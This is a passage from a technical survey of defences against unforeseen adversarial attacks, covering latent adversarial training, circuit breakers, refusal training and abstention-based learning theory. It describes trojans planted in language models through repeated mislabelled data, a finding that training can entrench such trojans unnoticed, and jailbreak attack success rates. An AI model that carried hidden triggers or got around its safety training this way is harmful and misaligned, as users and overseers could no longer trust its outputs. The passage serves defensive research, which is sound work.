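A second gradient search finds the two altered images whose features are farthest apart. In most experiments $h$ was the whole network, so the added term penalized changes in the class scores. The last column of the next table again counts an answer as correct only if it is correct under every attack tested: larger pixel changes, larger Euclidean changes, spatial warps, recolouring and the training attack itself.

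| Dataset and training attack | $\lambda$ | Unaltered | Training attack | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ | 0 | 82.8% | 47.5% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ | 0.5 | 72.9% | 48.8% | 12.6% |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ | 0 | 88.5% | 66.7% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ | 1 | 85.2% | 67.4% | 11.8% |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes), $L_\infty$ | 0 | 80.6% | 49.6% | 25.7% |
| ImageNette, $L_\infty$ | 0.1 | 78.0% | 50.8% | 31.8% |
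| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$ | 0 | 54.9% | 22.7% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$ | 0.2 | 49.0% | 25.0% | 3.5% |

The penalty lowered clean accuracy and hardly changed accuracy under the training attack, so a developer who tested only on that attack would have seen almost no benefit. Against the full list of attacks, the gain ranged from about 1 point on CIFAR-100 to about 11 on CIFAR-10. Most networks still failed on more than 85% of the images.

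Combining the penalty with PAT lowered accuracy on unaltered images less. With a small perceptual limit, this clean accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 85.1%, while accuracy against four attacks together rose from 2.1% to 24.9%. PAT alone needed twice the limit to reach a similar level (27.8%), and its clean accuracy was then 71.6%. Under the strongest perceptual attack, accuracy rose from 2.2% to 29.7%. But accuracy fell by about 7 points under both the $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ attacks, which Dai and colleagues ran with the stricter AutoAttack collection. Some of the gain on the other attacks might therefore disappear under stronger versions of those attacks.

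### Perturbing a hidden layer

The variation bound suggests a more direct approach. If an attack can harm a network only by moving its features, training could move the features directly and ignore the input. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, do this. They write the network as $g_\theta(f_\theta(x))$, where $f_\theta$ contains the layers up to some point and $g_\theta$ the rest, and solve

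$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The algorithm is adversarial training with the perturbation applied to a hidden layer instead of the input. The assumed attacker can't change the hidden layer directly, but training with perturbations there is meant to prepare the network for inputs that nobody has thought of.

They expect a search in the hidden layers to expose unforeseen failures because a network's later representations are more compressed and abstract than its inputs. A trojan, for example, is a behaviour that someone plants by tampering with the training data and that a particular trigger sets off. A search in the hidden layer can start from an ordinary image and only has to reach the internal state that the trigger would produce, whereas a search through images would have to find the trigger itself.

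The search includes some hidden states that correspond to no real input. Casper and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it may make up for attacks that developers miss. It could also waste some of the network's capacity on impossible cases. To limit this waste, they keep each perturbed activation within the range that occurs in the current batch.

If an altered input $z$ moves the hidden layer by at most $\varepsilon$, its loss is at most the worst loss in the formula, whatever the kind of alteration. This guarantee doesn't cover a trigger that moves the hidden layer by $2\varepsilon$, and a developer can't check whether an attack nobody has invented would stay within $\varepsilon$.

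The network can also satisfy the objective without becoming more robust. If the early layers double their outputs and the later layers halve them, every prediction stays the same, but a fixed-size change to the hidden activations has half the effect. Casper and colleagues also tried a distance that adjusts for each unit's typical activations, but it made no clear difference to the results.

### Eighteen unseen attacks and eight trojans

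For the image experiment, Casper and colleagues planted eight trojans in a ResNet-50 by training it on altered ImageNet data. Four used a 64-by-64-pixel patch as the trigger, and four used a feature that already occurs in some photographs. Each trigger produced a randomly chosen wrong label. They then trained the network for one more pass on clean data with adversarial changes to the pixels, adversarial changes to the activations after the last convolutional block, or random changes of the same size to those activations.

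They tested the resulting models on unaltered images, on the eight triggers, and on 18 of the attacks that Kaufmann and colleagues collected. They left out the two standard pixel attacks because these would have resembled the attacks used in adversarial training.

Each method ran with several perturbation sizes, and they saved the network at several points. This gives a scatter of networks with different balances of clean and robust accuracy. The Pareto frontier consists of the networks that no other network beats on both, and the area under it summarizes how good the available trade-offs are. Latent adversarial training supplied every network on the frontier. Compared with adversarial training on pixels, it increased the area by

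- 68% more for the 18 attacks;
- 68% more for the patch trojans;
- 1.5% more for the trojans with natural triggers.

These percentages are relative differences between two improvements, not accuracy points. If pixel training had enlarged the area by 10 units, a 68% larger gain would be 16.8 units. The two methods were practically equal for natural triggers.

Casper and colleagues chose the layer by comparing clean and robust performance across layers, so their results are for the method's best layer. A developer without suitable attacks to test on might choose a worse one. They also report that the method needs more tuning than ordinary adversarial training, and that nobody has a principled way to choose the perturbation size, because distance in a hidden layer has no obvious meaning.

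The pixel training made most of the networks less robust to the 18 attacks, though some improved. Kaufmann and colleagues had found that such training could help against their attacks, so its effect seems to depend on the settings.

### Smaller gains and stronger trojans in language models

Hidden perturbations have a practical advantage for text because gradient methods apply to the vectors inside the model but not directly to words, which can't be changed in tiny steps. For language models, hidden perturbations are therefore compared with training that perturbs the word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the model's input.

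One test used DeBERTa, a language model with 24 layers, to detect descriptions of people being injured. Casper and colleagues planted eight trojans by repeating eight mislabelled examples 250 times each, then perturbed the third layer while training on clean data. The gain in Pareto area was 1.1% larger than with embedding perturbations for human-written attacks, and 1.0% larger for the trojans. The benefit was mostly in networks with a balanced trade-off, and the other methods sometimes did better at the extremes.

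They also trained the chat model Llama-2-7B on equal numbers of desirable and undesirable texts, with eight trojans among the desirable ones. They then trained it further on desirable text to try to make it forget the rest. They did this with two datasets, using the same trojans in both.

| Dataset | Forgetting undesirable text | Forgetting trojans |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues | No clear difference | Hidden layer better |
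| BeaverTails (harmful and harmless answers) | Hidden layer better | Embeddings better |

The reversal on trojans is hard to explain, since only the surrounding text differed. In some configurations, all three kinds of training, including the one with random perturbations, entrenched a trojan further. None of the training data contained the triggers, so a developer who ran this training as a precaution could have strengthened a hidden behaviour without any sign of it in the data.

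Llama-2-7B was the largest model in the study, which did not test jailbreaks, meaning prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

The method also requires a lot of computation. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, estimate that an eight-step inner search accounts for about two-thirds of it. They run the search on a copy of the model with a quarter of its feed-forward units removed, then apply the resulting perturbation to the full model. They also freeze the model and train only a small correction to its hidden states. Together, these changes cut the computation per training step by 29.6% on average, with a moderate loss of robustness. The correction worked in early and middle layers but was generally ineffective in late ones. It also had to cover a stretch of the text, because attention can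 carry disturbances from uncorrected words to the model's answer.

### Steering the perturbation towards a known harm

In the original method, the hidden perturbation raises the loss in any way it can. Casper and colleagues suggested a targeted version for future work, in which the perturbation pushes the model towards a particular bad output. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses such a version, with a harmless answer $y$ and a harmful answer $\tilde y$ for each prompt:

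$$\min_\theta\max_{\|\delta\|_2<6}\; L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),y\big) - L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\tilde y\big).$$

The perturbation is chosen to make the harmless answer less likely and the harmful one more likely, and training does the reverse. The perturbation acts on the embeddings and three later layers.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) trains models not to leak private information by applying perturbations at four depths and using a loss with four terms. One term rewards safe answers, another penalizes leaks under the worst perturbation, and the other two preserve the model's ordinary behaviour.

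The targeted version is somewhat less general because the developer needs examples of what an attack would achieve, though they still don't need to know how it works.

### Listing harmful outputs instead of attacks

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argue that this is a good trade for models that generate text. An attacker can phrase a request for dangerous instructions in countless ways, but every successful attack has to make the model write the instructions. A developer can't list every phrasing, but can describe the kinds of text the model should never write. If the model has a recognizable internal state while writing such text, training can disrupt that state regardless of which prompt led to it.

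Their method, representation rerouting, needs two datasets. The circuit breaker set contains harmful text, and the retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound alarming. For models that already refuse harmful requests, the retain set also includes examples of refusals to preserve that behaviour. These models seldom reach the harmful state because they refuse first, so Zou and colleagues removed the requests from some of the harmful examples and kept only the answers. The model then processes the harmful text without a request to refuse.

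Let $r_0(x)$ be the hidden representation of a text in the original model and $r_\theta(x)$ the one in the model being trained. The two losses are

$$L_{\text{reroute}} = \max\big(0,\; \cos(r_0(x_s), r_\theta(x_s))\big), \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \|r_0(x_r)-r_\theta(x_r)\|_2,$$

where $x_s$ comes from the circuit breaker set and $x_r$ from the retain set. The two models start out identical, so the cosine is 1. It falls to 0.5 when the new representation is at 60 degrees to the old one and to 0 at a right angle, where the loss stops pushing. The retain loss keeps ordinary text where it was. At step $t$ of $T$, training minimizes

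$$\alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)L_{\text{reroute}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_{\text{retain}}.$$

Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and ends with the two losses weighted equally. The method uses no perturbations, so training needs no inner search. When the finished model starts to produce harmful text, its internal state no longer supports the continuation, and the output may become incoherent rather than a polite refusal.

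Zou and colleagues tested the method on two language models. The adversarially trained version of Mistral had learned to resist one automated attack, GCG. The average in the table covers nine attacks and a test that uses plain harmful requests. MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10, and Open LLM averages several tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| | Mistral-7B, original | Adversarial training | Rerouting | Llama-3-8B, original | Rerouting |
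|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| Success of GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Success of TAP-Transfer, another automated attack | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% | 17.4% | 2.1% |
| MT-Bench | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Open LLM | 65.4 | 61.2 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 68.3 |

Adversarial training did better than rerouting on GCG, the attack it was trained on, but much worse on TAP-Transfer. It also lowered both capability scores, while rerouting left them almost unchanged. Those scores don't measure refusals, however, and rerouting raised the share of requests that Llama-3 refused in a sample of real conversations from 2.2% to 6.2%.

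Later attacks overcame defences of this kind, so these 2024 figures show resistance only to the attacks that Zou and colleagues tried.

The list of outputs also has to be fairly complete. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harm at a time, protection was strong within that category, but its strength in other categories depended on how similar they were. Training on broad categories such as illegal activities carried over better than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime. Development also involved some attacks, since Zou and colleagues chose the method's settings using a validation set of attack prompts.

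The argument applies only where some outputs are harmful in themselves. When an image classifier labels a dog as a cat, "cat" is an ordinary label that is wrong only for that picture. Zou and colleagues say that their method offers no defence in that case.

### Training on plain harmful requests

A developer may find it easier still to collect harmful requests with no attack in them and train the model to refuse those. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such training carries over to disguised requests. The method leaves the language model's weights unchanged and adjusts a fifth of its attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. It multiplies each selected head's output by a factor between 1/5 and 5 that depends on the head's current input. The method learns which heads to adjust and how to set their factors at the same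 time.

The training data consisted of only 15 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 15 harmless prompts paired with the original model's own answers. Obidov and colleagues varied the source of the harmful prompts and tested five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on nine kinds of harmful prompt.

| Harmful training prompts | Harmful prompts rejected | Harmless prompts answered | Alarming but harmless prompts refused |
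|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 71.2% | 99.1% | 8.6% |
| Plain requests only | 96.4% | 98.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacks written by people | 98.3% | 97.0% | 11.1% |
| GCG attacks | 97.2% | 98.0% | 11.4% |
| Five of each | 96.6% | 97.7% | 10.1% |

Training on plain requests did about as well as training on the mixture (96.44% against 96.58%). One of the nine kinds of test prompt was itself a plain request, but on the other eight, training on plain requests still raised the average rejection rate from 68.8% to 96.1%. Training on attacks written by people worked slightly better, though the model then answered somewhat fewer harmless prompts.

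The original models already refused 90% of the plain requests, and the refusals used in training came from their own behaviour. The method may therefore mostly teach models that already refuse plain requests to refuse disguised ones too. If so, it would help less with a model that did not already refuse plain requests.

The test prompts in the table were fixed. Obidov and colleagues also ran two attacks that adapted to the defended models, which were again trained only on plain requests. The defended models rejected 85.2% of these attacks on average, compared with 59.2% for the original models. They had rejected 94.7% of fixed prompts of the same two kinds, so adapting the attacks nearly tripled their success rate, from 5.3% to 14.8%. The weakest defended model, DeepSeek-7B, rejected only about 72% of the adaptive attacks.

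## Learning when the possible changes are unknown, and when to abstain

None of these stand-ins guarantees anything about an attack that affects the model differently. Learning theory does offer guarantees when nobody can specify the perturbation set, but only if the learner can either query an attacker during training, or see the unlabeled test inputs in advance and abstain on some of them.

### Training on an attacker's successes

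Montasser and colleagues compare three ways in which a learner might have access to an attacker:

- A perfect attack oracle takes a classifier and a labelled example. It returns an altered version that the classifier gets wrong, or confirms that the perturbation set contains none.
- An imperfect attacker, such as projected gradient ascent, may miss alterations that would have worked.
- A live attacker targets the model in use, and the learner can update the model after each successful attack.

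Their simplest algorithm, CycleRobust, uses a perfect oracle and an online learner, meaning one that updates its classifier after each mistake:

1. Query the oracle about each training example in turn.
2. When the oracle returns a misclassified input, pass it to the online learner with the original example's label, and continue with the updated classifier.
3. Repeat until a full pass over the training data produces no mistakes.

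The algorithm receives only members of the perturbation set that have caused errors, not the full set. A developer can defend against several sets at once by querying a separate oracle for each.

The procedure resembles adversarial training, but it comes with a proof that the classifier's robustness carries over to new examples. If the online learner makes at most 10 mistakes on any sequence of inputs, CycleRobust stops after at most 11 passes over 100 training examples, or 1,100 queries. The final classifier depends only on the examples whose altered versions caused a mistake, and there are at most 10 of these. The remaining 90 or more therefore work much like held-out test data, and the classifier resists every permitted attack on them. The number of training examples needed for a given robust risk grows in proportion to the limit on mistakes.

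The proof assumes that some classifier in the class has a robust risk of zero. Without that assumption, a variant of the algorithm guarantees a robust risk of about twice the best achievable.

### VC dimension, Littlestone dimension and the cost of not knowing

Whether such a limit on mistakes exists depends on the class of rules the learner chooses from. Two numbers describe the complexity of a class. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. A class with a finite VC dimension can be learned from random examples. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best online learner when some rule in the class fits all the labels. A class is online learnable if this number is finite.

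The VC dimension and the Littlestone dimension can be very different. Thresholds on a line, which label an input "harmless" up to some cutoff and "harmful" above it, are an example. A threshold can give a single input either label, but it can't label the lower of two inputs harmful and the higher one harmless, so the VC dimension is 1. The Littlestone dimension is infinite because an adversary can force mistakes forever. It presents the midpoint of the range where the cutoff might lie, waits for the learner's prediction and announces the opposite label, then repeats this on the half of the range that remains.

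If the learner knows the perturbation set, any class with finite VC dimension can be learned robustly. Montasser and colleagues prove that if the learner has only a perfect oracle, robust learning is possible exactly when the class is online learnable. They use the CycleRobust algorithm to show that online learnability is sufficient, and thresholds to show why it is necessary.

Suppose half of all inputs are harmless and located at 0, and the other half are harmful and located at 1. An attacker can move a harmless input anywhere up to a secret point $a$, and a harmful one anywhere above $a$. A classifier with its cutoff at $a$ resists every attack, but any other classifier is vulnerable on at least one of the two kinds of input, so its robust risk is at least 50%. A developer who knows the perturbation set knows $a$, while a learner with only an oracle has to search for it. The oracle may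 return points so close to the current cutoff that each reveals only whether $a$ is higher or lower, so no fixed number of queries is enough to find $a$ on a continuous line.

This search is short because computers store numbers with limited precision. With 32-bit values, there are about 4.3 billion possible cutoffs, and halving the range each time finds the right one after at most 32 mistakes. The number of queries has to grow in proportion to the Littlestone dimension for thresholds, but the proved minimum for other classes is far lower, so better algorithms may exist. In a second algorithm by Montasser and colleagues, the number of training examples needed doesn't depend on the Littlestone dimension, but the number of queries grows exponentially with the VC dimension.

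### Imperfect and live attackers

With an imperfect attacker, the developer can keep each classifier until an attack succeeds, then update it, and release the first one that survives a set number of attacks in a row. If the Littlestone dimension is 32 and the required number is 1,000, this process produces at most 33 classifiers and takes at most 33,000 attacks. A classifier that fails on at least 1% of attacked examples has at most about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000 attacks, so the chance of releasing one that bad is at most about 0.14%. The guarantee covers only the attacker that the developer queried.

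Against a live attacker, the total number of successful attacks is at most the Littlestone dimension, however often the attacker changes methods. This bound again requires that the class contain a perfectly robust classifier. The developer must also learn the correct label after each attack and update the model before the next one. Updating in time could be easier for an image filter on a company's own servers than for software that users install and rarely update.

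### Why arbitrary test inputs require abstention

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) does not use a perturbation set. The training inputs come from a distribution $P$, and the test inputs may come from any other distribution $Q$. In a harder version, an adversary studies the trained classifier and then chooses the test inputs one by one. If the classifier has to label every input, an adversary who finds one input it misclassifies can submit that input repeatedly and raise the error rate to 100%.

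Abstention alone doesn't solve the problem of unknown changes if the learner must decide in advance which inputs to reject. Suppose the correct rule labels an input positive when it lies in one unknown interval, and all the training examples are negative. The interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring training examples. If the learner accepts inputs from a gap, the adversary can put all the test inputs there, but if it rejects every gap, it rejects nearly all future inputs, including ordinary ones.

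The learner therefore needs to see the test inputs, without their labels, before it decides what to reject. Whether it abstains on an input depends on the whole batch, whereas randomized smoothing abstains when the classifier's predictions on noisy copies of that input are too evenly split. A service that classifies images immediately, without waiting for a batch, could still run the method once a day and send the rejected images to a person.

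### Rejectron on an interval

The algorithm, Rejectron, looks for rules that fit the training data equally well but disagree about the test data:

1. Train an ordinary classifier $h$ on the labelled examples.
2. Among the rules that agree with $h$ on every training example, find the one that disagrees with $h$ on the most test inputs not yet rejected.
3. If the two disagree on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the test set, reject every input on which they disagree and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

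Suppose there are 1,000 training inputs, all negative, so $h$ labels everything negative. Of 1,000 test inputs, 300 lie between 4.01 and 4.02, a gap with no training examples. Rejectron finds a classifier that labels only this interval positive, which fits all the training data but disagrees with $h$ on 30% of the test set. It rejects every input in the gap. If no other gap contains more than 12 test inputs, the next disagreement is at most 1.2%, which is below an $\epsilon$ of 5%, so the algorithm stops.

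The correct rule also fits the training data, so it was one of the candidates in step 2. When the algorithm stops, the inputs that Rejectron accepts and on which $h$ disagrees with the correct rule therefore make up at most 5% of the test set. Each round rejects more than 5% of the test set, so there are fewer than 20 rounds. Rejectron never rejects a training example, and fewer than 20 rules describe everything it rejects. If a region that simple contains no training examples, it is unlikely to contain many future inputs from the training distribution.

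Goldwasser and colleagues call this PQ learning. For a class with VC dimension $d$ and $n$ inputs in each dataset, they prove that with probability $1-\delta$

$$\Pr_P[\text{reject}] \le \epsilon^*, \qquad \Pr_Q[\text{accept and misclassify}] \le 2\epsilon^*, \qquad \epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

Intervals have a VC dimension of 2. With 100,000 inputs in each dataset and $\delta = 0.01$, Rejectron rejects at most 4.5% of inputs from the training distribution and misclassifies at most 9.0% of test inputs. With 1,000 inputs, $\epsilon^*$ is about 41%, which is too high to be useful.

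Apart from logarithmic factors, $\epsilon^*$ falls as $\sqrt{d/n}$, so halving it takes about four times as much data. Without a shift, the error of ordinary learning falls as $d/n$, so halving it takes only about twice as much. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower rate is unavoidable for some classes, even with unlimited unlabelled test data. If an adversary chooses the test inputs, a shortage of either training or test inputs limits the result.

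### How much of the test data the learner may reject

The guarantee limits rejections on the training distribution but sets no fixed limit for the test data, because sometimes the learner ought to reject most of it. The two rates are related by

$$\Pr_Q[\text{reject}] \le \Pr_P[\text{reject}] + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

Here $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$ is the total variation distance, the share of probability that must move to turn $P$ into $Q$. If the learner rejects 2% of training inputs and the distance is 0.3, it may reject up to 32% of test inputs. If the two distributions don't overlap, the distance is 1 and the learner may reject everything.

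A tighter bound applies to inputs that also occur in training. If no input is more than $\Lambda$ times as common in the test data as in the training data, the share of inputs the learner rejects is at most $\Lambda$ times as large in the test data as in the training data. When night photographs rise from 10% to 30% of an app's images, the total variation distance is 0.2, so the first bound allows 22% rejections. No photograph becomes more than three times as common, so the tighter bound allows only 6%. The learner can therefore reject a large share of some kind of input only if that kind was rare or absent in training.

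The guarantee assumes that the correct label of each input stays the same. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of laws on illegal images, which depend only on the image. If the law changed between training and use, the guarantee would no longer hold. The rule that determines the correct labels must also belong to the class of rules the learner considers. If the best rule in that class is wrong on 2% of both the training and the test distribution, no learner can guarantee error and rejection rates both below 5%. Rejections may also fall mostly on groups that are rare in the training data, in which case collecting more varied data would be better than abstaining.

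### Repeated mistakes and capital letters

In their experiments, Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on 56,000 examples of eight lower-case handwritten letters from the EMNIST dataset and tested them on two sets of 48,000. Half of each test set was ordinary lower-case letters. In the first set, the other half came from an adversary that found one misclassified image of each letter and submitted 3,000 copies of it, each with a tiny change to one pixel. In the second set, the other half was capital letters.

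They tested a simplified, one-round version of an unsupervised variant of Rejectron. It trains a second model to distinguish training inputs from test inputs, then rejects the inputs that look most like test data. On both test sets, with a suitable cutoff, it rejected few ordinary letters and made few errors on the inputs it accepted.

They also tested SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns from the training data alone when to abstain. Its error rate was 0.8% on the set with capitals but 76.8% on the set with repeated mistakes. The 76.8% figure seems to cover only the adversary's images, since half of that set was ordinary letters, which SelectiveNet almost never got wrong.

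The comparison shows what a learner gains from seeing the test inputs, but the adversary was easy to detect because it submitted 24,000 near-copies of only eight images, which a model can easily tell apart from ordinary handwriting. An attacker who used many different mistakes would be harder to separate from the training data. The one-round version also lacks the full algorithm's guarantee.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole test set

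Testable learning with distribution shift (TDS) takes a coarser approach, in which the learner either rejects the entire test set or accepts it and returns a classifier with a low error rate on it. The learner must accept with high probability if the test and training distributions are the same. Researchers introduced TDS because step 2 of Rejectron requires finding the rule with the fewest mistakes on a dataset, which is NP-hard even for some very simple classes of rules.

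Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that any efficient TDS learner that works for every training distribution can be turned into an efficient PQ learner. A TDS learner seems much less useful, because it can only accept or reject the whole test set, while a PQ learner judges inputs separately. The conversion works because a rejection reveals a difference between the training and test datasets.

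Suppose the TDS learner accepts batches of 1,000 training inputs 50 percentage points more often than batches of 1,000 test inputs. Replacing the training inputs with test inputs one at a time must lower the chance of acceptance by at least 0.05 points at some step. That step gives a test that distinguishes single inputs slightly better than chance. The conversion combines many such tests to sort inputs into regions and handles each region according to what it contains:

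- Where the TDS learner now accepts, use the classifier it returns.
- Where nearly all inputs come from the test data, abstain.
- Where nearly all inputs come from the training data, give any label, because few test inputs fall there.

PQ learning is believed to be intractable even for linear classifiers when the training distribution can be anything. If so, the equivalence means that TDS learning is intractable too. But Klivans and colleagues show that PQ learning of linear classifiers becomes efficient if the learner can ask for the labels of inputs of its own choosing before it sees the test data.

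Another option is to assume that the training inputs follow a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) uses this assumption to give PQ learners for several classes, along with TDS learners that accept a small shift instead of rejecting the whole test set. The algorithm searches for a polynomial whose square is much larger on average over the test inputs than it would be under the assumed distribution. The inputs where the square is very large are mostly outliers, so the algorithm rejects them and repeats the search. For linear classifiers with $d$ input features and noisy labels, the running time is roughly $d^{1/\epsilon^4}$, where $\epsilon$ is the target error. For a target of 10%, the exponent is on the order of 10,000, so the method is efficient only in the sense that its running time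 is polynomial in $d$ for a fixed $\epsilon$.

### Streams with injected inputs

Many systems receive inputs one at a time and can't wait for a batch. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) analyses a model in which some inputs come from a fixed clean distribution and an adversary injects the rest, which may be the majority. The learner predicts or abstains on each input and then sees the correct label, but never finds out which inputs were injected. A wrong prediction on any input counts against the learner, but an abstention counts only if the input was clean.

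Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, illustrate abstention with a processor that can save time by guessing which branch a program will take and starting on it early. A wrong guess wastes work, so the processor can instead abstain by waiting until the branch is known. Waiting gives up a possible gain in speed on ordinary programs, but it is the right choice on malicious inputs designed to cause wrong guesses.

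A learner that knows the clean distribution can keep track of the rules that fit the labels so far and measure the remaining uncertainty by how many fresh clean inputs those rules could still label in every possible way. For each new input, it computes how much uncertainty would remain under each label. If a lot would remain under both, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave more, so a mistake removes at least a quarter of the uncertainty. For a class with VC dimension 1 and a million inputs, Blanchard and colleagues prove that this learner makes at most 48 mistakes and, on average, abstains on at most two clean inputs.

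Without that knowledge, the learner can do much worse, as Edelman and Goel prove with a class of VC dimension 1. Suppose an adversary divides a million inputs into 1,000 blocks of 1,000, and only one block, chosen at random, is clean. In each block the inputs are drawn from 1,000 equally likely possibilities, one of which is positive, and nothing in earlier blocks reveals which. A learner that always abstains does so on all 1,000 clean inputs. A learner that predicts "negative" until it has seen a block's positive input makes a mistake in about 63% of the blocks, or 632 in total. In general, mistakes and abstentions on clean inputs add up to at least order $\sqrt{T}$ for $T$ inputs.

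*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first algorithm, AbstainBoost, that works for every class of finite VC dimension when the clean distribution is unknown. AbstainBoost needs a clean sample but has no way to identify the clean inputs, so it builds a separate weak learner for every small subset of the stream and every way of labelling that subset. At least one of these learners uses only clean inputs with correct labels, and a voting scheme does nearly as well as that learner. When the two kinds of error are balanced, both grow roughly as $T^{3/4}$.

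Blanchard and colleagues later closed the gap for adversaries that fix their injections in advance. A developer can choose any $\alpha$ from 0 up to 1 and get on the order of $T^\alpha$ mistakes and $dT^{1-\alpha}$ clean abstentions, and no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Nearly the same guarantee holds if the learner doesn't see the correct label after abstaining, as when a filter abstains on an image and is never told whether it was harmful.

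All these results assume that some rule in the class fits every label. Montasser (2026), in *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention*, allows arbitrary labels and compares the learner's mistakes with those of the best rule. His algorithm uses brackets, which are pairs of rules with other rules between them. A bracket predicts a label when its two rules agree and abstains when they disagree. For example, a bracket of thresholds with cutoffs at 4.1 and 4.2 abstains only between those values. The algorithm uses only brackets whose two rules agree on all the inputs from earlier blocks, so a new clean input is unlikely to fall where they disagree. It picks a bracket at random for each prediction and lowers the probability of picking those that make mistakes.

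The table compares these results for a million inputs and a VC dimension of 1. All the rows except the last leave out constant and logarithmic factors, and the row for arbitrary labels also leaves out factors that depend on the class.

| Result | Mistakes | Abstentions on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| AbstainBoost, balanced | 31,623 | 31,623 |
| Blanchard and colleagues, balanced | 1,000 | 1,000 |
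| Blanchard and colleagues, few mistakes | 32 | 31,623 |
| Montasser, arbitrary labels | 10,000 more than the best rule | 10,000 |
| Clean distribution known | 48 | 2 |

The missing factors can be large. The logarithmic factor in AbstainBoost's abstention bound is about 80 here, which raises the bound to 2.5 million, more than the number of inputs.

Adaptive adversaries, which choose each injection after seeing the learner's earlier decisions, are harder to handle. Blanchard and colleagues' results for these adversaries cover only classes with additional structure, such as linear classifiers. For a linear classifier with 10 features, their abstention bound contains the factor $10^5 \log^5 T$, which is about 50 billion for a million inputs, so the bound guarantees nothing useful. Montasser's method also handles adaptive adversaries and extends to neural networks built from units that output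 only 0 or 1.

### An agent that stops

For an agent that takes a series of actions, abstaining means stopping partway. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) study agents that imitate an expert and then act in an environment that responds differently, such as a self-driving car that learned on dry roads and meets a blizzard. The learner has recordings of the expert's situations and actions in the training environment, but only the situations from the new environment, as in dashcam videos that don't record the steering.

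Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, starts with a policy (a rule that chooses an action in each situation) that matches every recorded action. It then selects a small set of other matching policies as validators. The agent follows the first policy until any validator would act differently, then stops. The expert's own policy also matches the recordings, so the algorithm uses the videos from the new environment to choose validators that usually disagree with the first policy before the expert would.

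With a million candidate policies and 100,000 recordings from each environment, at most 140 validators are enough under one choice of settings. With 95% probability, the agent stops early on at most 2.0% of runs in the training environment. In the new environment, its expected cost before stopping exceeds the expert's by at most 22% of the highest possible cost of a run. The number of validators doesn't depend on the length of the task. The bound for applying Rejectron separately to each step of a 1,000-step task requires about a million times as many recordings.

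These figures apply when the policies always choose the same action in the same situation. For experts who act partly at random, Goel and colleagues add up small differences between the policies and stop when the total becomes too large.

The theory leaves out any harm that occurs after the agent stops. That is reasonable for a car that can pull over safely, but not for one that has to stop in the fast lane of a motorway or for a medical system that stops halfway through a treatment. The developer also needs recordings of an expert working in the new environment, so the method can't prepare an agent for conditions nobody has recorded.

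### Which algorithms a developer could run

Most of these algorithms serve to prove what is possible. For a stream of only 1,000 inputs and subsets of ten inputs, AbstainBoost would need about $2.7 \times 10^{26}$ weak learners, and its theorem requires subsets of more than 2,000. Montasser's algorithm avoids this search for clean subsets but has to keep a probability for every bracket. For linear classifiers with 10 features and a million inputs, the bound on the number of brackets is on the order of $10^{70}$ if the unstated constant in its exponent is 1.

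The learner that knows the clean distribution also needs very precise information about it. Edelman and Goel note that the number of samples needed to estimate this information directly would grow as $T$ to a power proportional to the VC dimension.

Rejectron is closer to practical use. A developer can carry out step 2 with ordinary training by labeling the training examples with $h$'s predictions, weighting them heavily, and labeling the test inputs with the opposite of $h$'s predictions. But ordinary training of a neural network may not find the rule with the fewest mistakes, and then the guarantee no longer applies. CycleRobust's guarantee likewise doesn't apply if its oracle misses any successful attack. Montasser and colleagues describe their methods as "perhaps not easily implementable".

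The one-round method from the letter experiment needs only a second classifier and a batch of unlabelled inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest it may be adequate in some applications. A developer can choose the cutoff by measuring how many held-out training inputs it rejects, and check whether those rejections fall mostly on one group. The error rate on accepted test inputs is harder to measure, because the developer needs correct labels for at least a sample of them.

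## Testing on attacks kept out of training

Augmentation, purification and training on stand-ins guarantee nothing about an attack the developer has never seen. The evidence for them comes from held-out attacks, meaning ones that played no part in training or tuning. A careful test has five steps:

1. State a claim that an experiment could contradict, including what the attacker may change and know.
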